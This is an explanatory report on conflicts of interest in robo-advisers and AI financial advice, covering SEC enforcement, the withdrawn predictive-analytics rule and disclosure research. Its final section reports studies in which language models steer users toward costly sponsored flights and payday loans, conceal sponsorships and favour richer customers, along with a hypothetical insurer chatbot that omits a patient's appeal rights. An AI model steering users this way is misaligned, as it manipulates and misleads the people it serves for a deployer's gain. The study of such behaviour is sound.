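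The four cases also can't show how common the practice is. The SEC chooses which firms to investigate, and a firm that clearly discloses its conflict may never face a charge, however much it steers its clients. Morningstar's review gives a rough idea for cash, since it found only a few services with large cash holdings. The review is less useful for funds, because Citi, UBS, SigFig and Wells Fargo did not tell prospective clients which funds they used.

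Morningstar also had concerns about a disclosed arrangement between the robo-adviser Titan and ARK, an outside investment company. Titan offers its clients a fund run by ARK. ARK can buy a stake in Titan that depends on how many clients Titan sends to the fund, and it pays Titan a fee for services. A firm can therefore have a reason to steer clients towards a product it doesn't own. Titan says it has procedures to protect clients' interests.

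### Studies of affiliated funds

No published study appears to have measured how often robo-advisers owned by fund companies choose their own funds, or what this costs clients compared with independent services. The closest evidence concerns model portfolios, which are ready-made lists of funds that human advisers use for their clients. A robo-adviser's portfolios are built in much the same way.

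Brogaard, Gerasimova and Liu (2021), in *Advising the Advisors*, studied the ETFs that fund companies and investment strategists recommended in model portfolios. An ETF with the same parent company as the portfolio's provider was about three times as likely to be added as an unaffiliated one, according to Financial Advisor's *Wall Street's Model Portfolio Boom Gets Slammed in New Paper*. The affiliated funds charged 0.06 percentage points more on average and returned 0.67 percentage points less for the year to date.

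The fee gap would cost a client $60 a year on $100,000. The gap in returns looks much more serious but is harder to interpret, because returns over part of a year vary widely. A provider might also have chosen its own fund because it knew the fund would do better in future. Brogaard and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found none.

Choosing a fund for a portfolio also brings money into that fund. Each recommended ETF received extra inflows of 1.1 percentage points a month, and investors who followed the recommendations paid less attention to fees and past returns. If robo-adviser clients behave the same way, a firm that put its own slightly expensive fund in a default portfolio would lose few clients.

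Kahraman, Li and Limburg (2025), in *Index Disruption*, found a similar pattern among ETFs that follow an index created by their own issuer. When the issuer was also an investment adviser, these ETFs charged higher fees than comparable funds and performed no better. Kahraman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that these issuers favour their own products and that investors find it hard to search for alternatives.

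Affiliated funds are not always a bad deal. Vanguard's robo-adviser uses Vanguard's own ETFs and charges as little as 0.20% a year, including fund costs. Betterment and Wealthfront, which began as independent services, charge 0.25% before fund costs. Fidelity's service uses in-house funds that charge nothing. Vanguard's was the only service to receive Morningstar's top rating, while Titan, which does not belong to a large fund company, received the lowest. Morningstar's *Are Robo-Advisors Still Worth It?* accepts in-house funds if they are sound and reasonably priced.

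A fair test would check whether the firm picked its own fund when a cheaper or better one of the same kind was available. Researchers could fill in the same questionnaires at many robo-advisers and compare the cost of each recommended portfolio with that of the cheapest equivalent. They would need no internal documents wherever the services disclose their funds.

### Are human advisers less conflicted?

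Human advisers also favour affiliated products. In *Conflicts of Interest among Affiliated Financial Advisors in 401(k) Plans*, Bazley, Cici and Liao (2025) studied workplace retirement plans whose adviser was affiliated with the company that keeps the plan's records. These advisers steered savers' money towards that company's own funds and reduced the savers' returns. The model portfolios that Brogaard and colleagues studied also reach clients through human advisers.

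Robo-advisers are cheaper than traditional advisers. A traditional adviser charges about 1% a year, or $1,000 on $100,000, while a typical robo-adviser charges $250. Even the client in the invented example, who pays no fee but forgoes $708, gives up less than the traditional adviser's fee. The lower price doesn't prove that the advice is less biased, because fund companies can run an advice service at little or no profit and still gain from fund fees and clients' cash, as InvestmentNews' *Schwab's decision to shut down Intelligent Portfolios Premium analyzed* explains. A human adviser may also do more for the money. For clients with more than $500,000, mistakes in tax and estate planning can cost more than the difference in fees, according to Blake (2026), in *AI Advisory Tools at Schwab and Vanguard Spare Advisors*.

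A human adviser may steer one client and not the next, and may leave no record of why. A robo-adviser gives the same portfolio to everyone with the same answers, so a regulator can test it with invented clients, but one setting that favors the firm affects every account. Ji (2017), in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries*, argued that robo-advisers can meet an adviser's legal duties and that regulators should concentrate on their conflicts of interest rather than the quality of their advice. The later cases against SoFi, Wahed, Schwab and Ally support that emphasis, but they do not establish whether a client is more likely to meet a conflict with software or with a person. That would take a study of similar clients who received both kinds of advice.

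### Language models in financial advice

Several large firms have retreated from robo-advice. InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025) reports that Schwab decided in late 2025 to close the version of its service that included human planners, after JPMorgan, UBS and U.S. Bank had pulled back. Schwab's basic service remains open. The SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts in predictive software, but Manatt notes that automated investment services are among the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2026.

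Financial firms are adding generative AI, mostly to support advice rather than generate it. Blake reports that Schwab and Vanguard launched tools in 2026 that help their human advisers handle more work. In August, Schwab introduced an AI service that comments on the portfolios of ordinary investors in Britain, according to Investment Week's *Charles Schwab launches AI-powered portfolio insights capability in UK* (2026). In early 2025, Morningstar had found no robo-adviser that planned to let AI generate recommendations, because of the risk that it would invent answers or leak personal data.

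A tool that only explains a portfolio can still favour the firm. If a client asks why 10.5% of her money is in cash, the tool could truthfully mention stability and deposit insurance but leave out what the bank earns on that cash. An auditor can read a conventional robo-adviser's cash share from a table and compare it with competitors' shares. To find a bias in the explanations, the auditor would have to ask the question many times, in different words, and record how often the answer mentions the bank's income.

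## The SEC's withdrawn rule on predictive analytics

An investment adviser in the United States can keep a conflict of interest if it explains the conflict fully and its clients consent. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule under which disclosure and consent would no longer be enough when a firm's software placed the firm's interest ahead of an investor's. The firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralize its effect. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

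### What the rule would have covered

The proposal grew partly out of concern about trading apps. In 2021 the SEC asked the public about game-like features, push notifications and other techniques that apps use to hold investors' attention, and received more than 2,300 comments. A professional game designer wrote that friends who had taken up day trading through the apps "talk more like gamblers than actual investors". A legal clinic at Pace University argued that live price alerts lead people to trade more often than is good for them. Robinhood, which runs one of the best-known apps, wrote that conflicts of interest are not new in finance and that investors can deal with them if firms disclose them properly.

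The rule's reach depended on three definitions in the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). A "covered technology" was any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". This would have covered robo-advisers, large language models and even a spreadsheet that uses past market correlations to suggest how to divide a portfolio. It would have excluded a web page that only shows an account balance and a chatbot that resets passwords.

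An "investor interaction" was almost any contact with an investor, including managing her account, sending her information and advertising to her. The rule would also have applied when a broker passed on a model's suggestion in a meeting. It exempted contact that was purely clerical or required by law. For brokers, only people investing for themselves or their households counted as investors. For advisers, the term covered every client and everyone who invested in a fund the adviser managed.

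The third definition, "conflict of interest," was the broadest. It applied whenever the technology took into account any interest of the firm or of a person working for it, however small the weight. The SEC looked at what went into the software, whether or not the firm gained at the client's expense. It reasoned that a firm could not tell whether one factor among thousands tilted the result until it had checked.

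The definition was too narrow in one respect, because it covered the interests of the firm and of individuals associated with it but not those of sister companies. The SEC cited its case against Schwab as a reason for the rule, yet the income from Schwab's cash holdings went to an affiliated bank. The SEC noticed the problem and asked for comments on whether to include affiliates.

### One app, step by step

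A hypothetical trading app shows each customer a ranked list of funds. Its model gives each fund up to 100 points for how well it suits the customer, then adds five points if the fund's manager shares revenue with the app. The table shows the result for a customer with $20,000 to invest.

| Fund | Points for suitability | Bonus | Final score | Customer's yearly fund fees | App's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
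| X | 90 | 0 | 90 | $20 | $0 |
| Y | 87 | 5 | 92 | $60 | $30 |
| Z | 86 | 5 | 91 | $20 | $30 |

Fund X suits her best but comes last.

The firm's first duty would have been to look for conflicts. They are easy to find in this app because the bonus is written into the formula. For models that are harder to interpret, the SEC suggested reviewing the source code and data, or building in features that explain each output. It also suggested A/B testing, in this case running the model with and without a single factor and comparing the results. Firms would have had to test each technology before launch, before any material change and periodically after that, since a model that keeps learning can drift. A firm that licensed its model from another company and couldn't inspect how it worked would have had the same duty.

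Next, the firm would have had to decide whether the conflict put its own interest ahead of its customers'. Suppose it runs the model on 10,000 customer profiles, and the bonus changes the top-ranked fund for 2,400 of them. If each of those customers puts $20,000 into Y instead of X, they pay a total of $96,000 a year more in fees and the app earns $72,000. The model would clearly be putting the firm's interest first. If the bonus never changed a ranking, the firm would still technically have had a conflict, but it could have kept the model unchanged.

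The rule would have allowed some conflicts of interest to remain even though they had an effect. In one of the SEC's examples, software sends investors a message to "hold steady" in a volatile market, but only once they have withdrawn a certain amount of fee-earning money. The firm benefits if they stay invested, but if the the message is mainly meant to stop them from overreacting, the firm could reasonably conclude that it was not putting its interests ahead of theirs.

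Finally, the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that failed the test. The app's owner could have eliminated this one by ending the revenue-sharing deals or deleting the bonus. Replacing the bonus with a proxy would not have worked. If the model favoured "popular" funds, for instance, and those funds were popular because the app had promoted them, the firm's interest would still have influenced the ranking.

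### What counted as neutralising

A firm that neutralised a conflict could leave its own interest in the model, as long as that interest no longer biased the result. One method the SEC proposed was a counterweight, such as giving more weight to the investor's costs. Suppose the app takes six points off Y for its higher fees. Y falls to 86, below X. But Z has the same fees as X, so it loses no points, keeps its bonus and moves to the top with 91. A counterweight based on cost corrects the ranking only for funds whose drawback is their cost. To correct it for every fund, the firm would have to subtract exactly what the bonus adds, which has the same effect as deleting the bonus.

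The SEC also allowed a firm to have trained staff check the model's output before it reached investors. That could work for a broker who prepares recommendations, but not for an app that shows its rankings directly to customers.

The proposal was unclear about whether the app could use revenue as a tie-breaker between two funds that suited the customer equally well. In one passage, the SEC accepted a conflict if the result was equally good for the investor with or without it. In another, it objected to software that gave more prominence to profitable investments over others "of equal or better quality". The first passage would seem to allow the tie-breaker, but the second would not. Firms would have needed a clear answer because a small bias has most of its effect when options are nearly tied.

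The rule would also have required firms to have written procedures for identifying, evaluating and addressing conflicts, and to review those procedures at least once a year. Firms would have had to keep a list of their covered technologies, the test results, the reasons for each decision and a note of every time someone altered or switched off a model. Brokers would have had to keep these records for six years. The records might have been as valuable as the ban, because an SEC examiner could have seen what the firm's own tests had shown, as the agency eventually did with Schwab's internal analysis.

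### Why the SEC did not want to rely on disclosure

Telling the app's customers about the bonus would not have satisfied the rule, and this was its main break with existing law. The change would have been even larger for apps that let customers choose for themselves, because Regulation Best Interest applies only to recommendations, and a ranked list may not legally count as one.

The SEC gave several reasons why disclosure might not be enough. Software can contact thousands of investors at once and adjust to each of them, so an accurate disclosure might have to be "lengthy, highly technical, and variable". A single general notice would tell investors too little, and notices with every message would be too many to read. Some features also work on people's habits and impulses, which more information does little to counter. In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of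 Predictive Data Analytics*, then-chair Gary Gensler presented the rule as building on firms' existing obligation not to put their own interests first.

The argument from complexity fits a neural network that learns from millions of trades, but the cases the SEC had brought involved simple conflicts. Schwab could have disclosed the conflict in its portfolios in one sentence that most clients could follow: "We keep 12% of your money in cash because our bank earns interest on it." A similar sentence would cover the five-point bonus in the invented app. The stronger argument against relying on disclosure is that people may not protect themselves even when they understand it.

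### Experiments on disclosure

The usual case for disclosure is that people who know about a conflict of interest can take it into account. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. In each pair, one participant saw a jar briefly from a distance and had to guess its value. An adviser who had looked at it closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high, and in some pairs the guesser knew this.

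Disclosure made the advice worse, because advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed. The guessers did not discount the advice enough. Suppose an adviser adds $3 to the true value without disclosure and $6 with it. A guesser who takes off $2 in response to the disclosure ends up $4 too high, instead of $3 too high without it.

A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to give biased advice because they have given fair warning. Cain and colleagues found that showing people the biased advice next to unbiased advice was one remedy for the listener's side of the problem. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, a news article about the first study, Moore argued more broadly that "the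 real problems are the conflicts themselves".

Disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah and colleagues found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing could look like an accusation. This effect is probably weaker with software, because an investor is unlikely to worry about offending an app.

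Other experiments had different results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) state theirs in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Advisers in the 2005 experiment had no such choice, but financial firms usually do. A firm that had to announce a five-point bonus on its ranking page might drop the bonus.

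Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that laboratory experiments disagree. Some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms limit the damage. Cain and Banker argue that these favourable results often come from unrealistic experiments in which the person disclosing a conflict is obviously lying on purpose. A doctor or financial adviser with a conflict may be sincerely biased, which leaves the client with much less evidence of the bias. The criticism is reasonable, though Cain co-wrote the original study and is defending its conclusion. It also applies in part to the jar-of-coins experiment, where strangers advised each other for small sums and had no reputation to lose.

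None of these experiments used an automated adviser, so only some of their findings carry over. Software cannot feel morally licensed, although the staff who choose its settings can. Software could still learn to exaggerate. If customers became wary of funds labeled "sponsored" and the firm trained its model on sales, the model might promote those funds harder to offset the wariness. The listener's problem carries over more directly, because a customer who reads that an app "may receive compensation" from some funds still doesn't know how much less to trust its advice about them.

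Software also makes Cain and colleagues' remedy easier to apply. A human adviser can't easily produce the advice he would have given without a commission, but the app could show its list with and without the bonus, side by side. The customer would see that X had moved from first place to last. An experiment could test this by giving some users the plain ranking, some a written disclosure and some both lists, and comparing what they bought. The SEC asked whether it should allow disclosure for technologies that ordinary people could easily understand, but existing experiments suggest it matters more whether investors can see the effect on their own choices.

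On balance, this evidence supports the SEC's doubts that disclosure alone is a sufficient safeguard. It does not show that removing a conflict always leaves investors better off, because a firm that loses revenue as a result may raise its fees or withdraw the service.

### Objections and replies

The commission voted three to two to propose the rule. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, its two Republican members, voted against.

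The rule was easiest to attack for its broad definitions, which covered even ordinary spreadsheets. Many people will see that as bad drafting in a rule about predictive analytics. The SEC argued that a narrower definition would soon be out of date, and that simple tools would need only simple checks. This is partly convincing, because a spreadsheet can favour the firm's own funds as effectively as a neural network can. But if the tool makes no difference, it is hard to see why the rule should apply to a broker who uses a spreadsheet and not to one who makes the same biased choice in his head. The SEC's best answer was that software spreads a bias faster and is easier to test.

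Cost was another objection. The SEC estimated what firms would spend on finding, judging and dealing with conflicts:

| | Firms with simple technology | Firms with complex technology |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 16,182 | 1,798 |
| Initial cost per firm | $11,150 | $156,100 |
| Annual cost per firm | $5,575 | $78,050 |
| Initial cost for all firms | $180 million | $281 million |
| Annual cost for all firms | $90 million | $140 million |

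Separate estimates for written policies, descriptions of each technology, annual reviews and records add up to about $43,400 a year per firm. For a firm with simple technology, that is nearly eight times the annual cost of dealing with the conflicts. The SEC tried to limit the burden by letting firms record all their simple spreadsheet models as a single entry. A small adviser might still reasonably have complained that it would spend most of its effort on paperwork.

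The SEC did not put a dollar value on the benefits, so its figures can't show whether the rule was worth the money. Customers of the invented app who end up in Y instead of X lose $40 a year. If every conflict cost each affected investor that much, the rule would have had to protect roughly 5.8 million people a year to break even on its annual cost of $231 million, not counting paperwork. The number would be much lower for conflicts like Schwab's, which could cost a client hundreds of dollars a year.

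Firms might also have given up useful tools. The SEC acknowledged that some would avoid a technology with no conflict of interest because they couldn't afford to prove it had none. This risk was greatest for large language models. A firm can't read all of a model's training data, and the SEC stated that a lack of visibility into the model would not excuse the firm. The SEC suggested adding features that explain outputs or limiting who could use the model. But a model's explanation of its own answer can be wrong, so a cautious firm might have kept its chatbot away from investment questions. That would have deprived some investors of cheap help and protected others from bad advice.

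Advisers and brokers also objected that they already had duties covering conflicts. In 2021, before the SEC drafted the rule, their main trade associations generally opposed new rules on apps. The rule did overlap with advisers' existing duties, but less with those of brokers whose customers pick their own investments. It would have changed the most for those brokers, and a version limited to them would have been cheaper and easier to defend. The SEC listed a similar version among the alternatives it considered.

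### Doubts about the SEC's authority

The SEC based the rule on two provisions that Congress added to the securities laws in 2010, one for advisers and one for brokers. Each lets the agency issue rules "prohibiting or restricting certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes". Read literally, those words cover a rule against conflicts of interest.

In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a different set of SEC rules for advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds. The SEC had based those rules partly on the same provision for advisers. The court held that Congress wrote the provision to protect retail customers, meaning ordinary individuals, and that it gave the SEC no power over private funds.

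The analytics rule would also have protected investors in private funds, and that part probably could not have survived the ruling. The ruling threatened the rest of the rule much less, because a customer choosing funds on an app is the kind of person the court thought Congress meant to protect. The SEC had also already asked whether to limit the adviser rule to retail investors. Firms could still have argued in court that the definitions were too broad or that the SEC had not justified the costs.

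### The withdrawal

By 2025 the commission had a new majority and a new chair, Paul Atkins. On 12 June it withdrew 14 proposals from the previous administration, including this one. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC did not assess the rule's merits. It said only that it did not intend to issue final rules on these proposals and would start with a new proposal if it returned to any of the subjects. According to Proskauer's *SEC Formally Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025), most observers had doubted that the new commission would adopt the proposals, and any new attempt would also need a fresh round of public comment. Atkins had recently described the agency as "returning rulemaking to regular order", as quoted in Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop*.

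Two of the other withdrawn proposals covered related gaps. One would have required advisers to check the outside companies they rely on, which could have included software suppliers. The other would have set an SEC standard for getting customers the best available terms on their trades. The SEC had cited that proposal, along with existing duties, when it left software that routes customers' orders out of the analytics rule, even though trading venues pay some brokers for those orders. After the withdrawals in June 2025, only the existing duties remained.

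Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows how many conflicts the tests would have found, whether firms could have made counterweights work or how many tools they would have abandoned. The SEC's stated concerns, its cost estimates and the comments it received are good evidence of what regulators and firms expected, but not of which of them was right.

### Financial regulators since the withdrawal

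The SEC still acts against conflicts of interest in automated advice, but under the older duty to disclose them. After the Ally order of March 2026, for example, Ally could keep offering its account with 30% in cash because it now disclosed the conflict. Under the withdrawn rule, Ally would have had to consider whether holding 30% in cash put its own interest first and, if so, change the portfolio.

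FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has also relied on existing rules. In a June 2024 notice, it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. Under one of those rules, a broker that offers a tool for simulating how an investment might turn out must explain how the tool selects securities and disclose whether it favours any of them. The invented app makes no forecasts, so its ranking might fall outside this rule, although FINRA's general requirement that communications be fair and balanced would still apply. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA also warned that an AI agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that harm investors. This warning is close to the SEC's concern about models that learn to serve the firm, but it creates no new duty.

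Britain and the European Union had already banned some payments rather than just requiring firms to disclose them. Since the end of 2012, Britain has barred financial advisers from taking commission from companies whose investment products they recommend to ordinary clients. EU law stops portfolio managers, and advisers who call themselves independent, from keeping such payments. These bans also apply to software, so a robo-adviser that manages portfolios in the EU could not keep a revenue share like the one in the invented app. But the bans are aimed at payments from other companies. A firm can still profit by putting its own funds in a client's portfolio, and other rules have to deal with that conflict.

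Neither Britain nor the EU has adopted a rule on conflicts in AI advice like the one the SEC proposed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. It relies on existing requirements such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, similarly told firms in May 2024 that their duty to act in clients' best interests applies whatever tools they use. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses of AI, but does not list investment advice.

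## How language models behave when deployer and user conflict

Financial regulators have no specific rule for conflicts of interest in AI advice, so a good deal depends on the companies that make language models. These companies decide whose instructions a model should follow when a deployer and a user want different things. Researchers have begun to test what models do in these conflicts, mostly with shopping and travel assistants.

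### What OpenAI allows a deployer to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of October 2025 ranks instructions in five levels, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict:

1. OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override, such as the ban on helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction
2. Rules that only OpenAI can change, such as the requirement to obey the law
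3. The deployer's instructions (OpenAI calls deployers "developers")
4. The user's requests
5. Default guidelines on matters such as swearing, which a deployer or user can change without saying so outright

OpenAI lets deployers limit the topics a model discusses, give it a name, keep its instructions secret, and have it argue one side of a political question without telling users. It allows this because it expects companies that restrict their users too heavily to lose them to competitors. That is plausible for a shop, but a patient can't easily change insurers during a nursing-home stay.

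One fixed rule bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or any other maker of language models. In OpenAI's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free version of ChatGPT, and the approved answer is that the free version may be enough. The rule does not mention the deployer's revenue. If a bank tells the model to promote the bank's credit card, the model should generally do so.

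Users have less protection from deception than many would expect. By default, the model must not lie or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, but a deployer can override this with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company tells its chatbot, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to answer "I'm not sure" if anyone asks which model it uses. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, so the remedy is action against the deployer's account, not a refusal by the model.

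OpenAI sets a stricter standard for its own products. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it commits never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. It encourages other companies to follow its principles for consumer products but does not require them to. The same model may therefore answer a question about savings accounts differently in ChatGPT and on a bank's website.

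### A shop's silence and an insurer's

In OpenAI's Acme example, the shop's assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and offers Acme's own instead. It is also instructed not to bring up other stores, and not to disparage them if a customer asks.

Little can go wrong here because the customer knows that she is talking to Acme and that other shops exist. At worst, she pays somewhat more than she needed to.

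Suppose an insurer adapts the instruction, telling its assistant not to bring up appeals and to steer members who complain about a denial towards services their plan covers. A woman in a nursing home has received notice that her coverage ends on Friday. On Wednesday evening she asks the assistant whether she can do anything about it. The assistant replies that her plan covers nursing visits at home and offers to arrange one.

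The reply is true and as polite as Acme's, but it doesn't mention that she has until noon on Thursday to ask for a fast review by an independent body. Without knowing this, she may go home too early or stay and pay for each day herself. Unlike Acme's assistant, which doesn't mention other companies' products, the insurer's assistant leaves out information about what the insurer itself may owe her.

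OpenAI's rules give some protection to a policyholder who can appeal an insurer's decision. By default, the model should mention her right to appeal, because knowing about it would materially change her understanding. The model also may not quietly apply a deployer's instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the deployer has marked them as confidential. In OpenAI's example, a deployer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The approved reply explains that the model can't use miles and then gives the distance in kilometres. An insurer's assistant could similarly tell the policyholder that it can't discuss appeals but that her written notice explains them.

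The insurer could remove most of this protection by marking its instructions as confidential and explicitly ordering the model not to mention appeals. The model would still have to obey the law, which would probably keep it from telling her that she has no right to appeal, since Medicare gives her one. But the law might not prevent the model from changing the subject, because the nursing home must already have given her the written notice.

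When there is no such instruction, OpenAI wants its model to be quite forthcoming about appeals. In another of its examples, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. In the approved reply, the model refuses to help with the forgery but offers to explain how to appeal an insurer's decision.

### A sponsored flight at nearly twice the price

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow these rules, so the rules are weak evidence of how the models behave. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including OpenAI's, as a travel site's booking assistant. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a customer asked for help with a flight, the model could choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at a little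 over half the price.

Wu and colleagues ran each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer 100 times. They picked the sponsored airlines at random, so any bias toward particular airlines would cancel out. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

In a related test, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. The table shows results for four of the most capable models in the study. The last two rows cover only the replies that brought up the sponsored alternative.

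| | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Described the sponsored alternative more favourably | 96% | 36% | 19% | 2% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship | 37% | 89% | 70% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus steered users toward the sponsored flights least but almost never disclosed the sponsorship, while Grok 4.1 Fast steered them most and disclosed it most often. A regulator who tested only for disclosure would therefore rank these models in nearly the opposite order from one who tested only for steering.

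Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the price, length or stops of any flight. The models steered customers through what they mentioned, how they described it and what they left out, much as the opioid menu in Practice Fusion's software did. A ban on false statements would not have prohibited this steering. OpenAI's default against withholding important information arguably covers the sponsorship, but GPT-5.1 usually didn't mention it.

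Wu and colleagues argue that the rates reflect each model's default behaviour, because the system prompt left the choice open. This is their reply to the objection a deployer could make that the models did their job, since a travel agency's staff would also promote its partners. The range from 28% to 83% supports them, because models that were only following instructions would have had more similar rates. They also argue that websites should answer for what their chatbots do, as well as the companies that make the models, which seems right because the website writes the system prompt.

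### Customers' wealth and the site's commission

The models treated richer customers worse, recommending the more expensive sponsored flight to an average of 64% of customers with well-paid occupations and 49% of those who appeared disadvantaged. This is partly defensible, because a wealthy traveller will miss the extra money less. But the models also recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time when the customer had only enough money for the cheap one. Banks and brokers know far more about their clients' finances than a travel site does, so models deployed there could tailor their recommendations to clients' wealth more precisely.

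The size of the commission mattered much less than the customer's wealth. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. For a customer with $50,000, the model recommended the sponsored flight 78% of the time at a 1% commission and 82% at a 20% commission. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by nearly 80 percentage points.

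This differs from the economic model in which software puts a weight *w* on the firm's margin. In the repeat study, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, a difference of about $750. A 20% commission on the sponsored flight is worth about $270. If only the customer's loss and the commission counted, the system would recommend the sponsored flight only if *w* exceeded 0.74. At a 1% commission, *w* would have to exceed 0.98. A system that weighed the firm's profit should therefore have recommended the sponsored flight much less often at 1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems instead to have followed the request to favour sponsors regardless of the size of the commission. A deployer with very little to gain could therefore cause a large bias by requesting it.

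### Asking the model to compare

Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran each experiment 100 times on each model, randomly varying the customer's wealth, the reasoning style and the wording of the system prompt. To look for ways users could protect themselves, they then added a short request to the customer's message and ran the flight test again.

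| What the customer adds | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 53% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20% | 17% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 4% | 2% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2% | 7% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1% | 0% |

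The last request, which needs no technical skill, worked best. It asks for a table and tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That second instruction worked nearly as well without the table. The experiment can't show how much a table would help a customer who leaves the choice to the model, as people often do when they want advice.

Changing the system prompt helped less. Without any extra instruction, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials. An instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer lowered the rate to 26%. Maier and colleagues conclude that a customer who adds one sentence can do better than a site operator who rewrites the whole prompt. The comparison is not quite fair, because the customer's sentence specified which flight to choose, while the operator's specified only whose interests to serve. An operator who wanted neutral advice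 could also remove the instruction to favour sponsors.

Vague instructions to be loyal seem unreliable. In Wu and colleagues' tests, many models became less biased when the system prompt told them to serve only the customer, but they often still showed some bias. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly became more biased, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time under that instruction. This result is hard to explain, and other researchers should try to repeat it. A bank that adds "put the client first" to its prompt would have to test whether the advice improves.

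The customer's remedies also have limits outside a travel site. A person has to suspect a conflict before she thinks of asking for a comparison, and she needs to know what it should include. The travel assistant had information on both flights, but a bank's assistant might have information only on the bank's own funds, and a table of three of them would leave out a cheaper fund sold elsewhere. Price is also a poor guide to medical care. The woman in the nursing home would need a comparison that included the appeal, which she hasn't heard of.

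### How far to trust the percentages

In these experiments, another language model usually judges whether each reply recommended the sponsored flight. When Maier and colleagues had three different models judge the same replies from the open models, the average recommendation rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The judges disagreed even more about whether a reply had concealed the sponsorship, so the figures on disclosure are less reliable than those on recommendations. The effect of asking for a table barely depended on the judge.

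Small technical choices also affected the results. In an early attempt, Maier and colleagues gave the judge too little room to finish its reasoning, and the sponsored rate appeared to be under 5%. In another, the judge's input included the tested model's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors. The judge counted this as disclosure, although the customer would never have seen it.

Their figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo may also be further from the original than they believe. They found a rate of 61% and compare it with 70%, which they get by treating Wu and colleagues' figure of about 0.85 as log-odds, where zero means an even chance. But Wu and colleagues report zero for Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning, which never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers. The original figures therefore appear to be probabilities, which would make the gap about 24 points instead of nine.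 Both studies find a large bias, but neither establishes its exact size.

Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. The two highest rates, 81% and 73%, came from Qwen models released in February and April 2026. Larger Claude and Gemini models treated customers better than smaller ones in the same family, while larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated customers worse. The open models in the study are mostly small, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are years old. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests, so the results for particular products are already out of date.

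### Payday loans

Some sponsored products can do lasting damage to customers. Wu and colleagues tested how ten models responded when a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when doing so was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested these lenders, while each of the other nine models did so more than 60% of the time.

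The condition about the user's benefit makes this result more worrying. A model could have followed the system prompt exactly without ever mentioning the lenders, because an expensive loan rarely helps someone who is already struggling with debt. Most of the models seem to have ignored the condition. The result for Claude 4.5 Opus shows that a model can follow a deployer's instructions and still leave out a harmful product.

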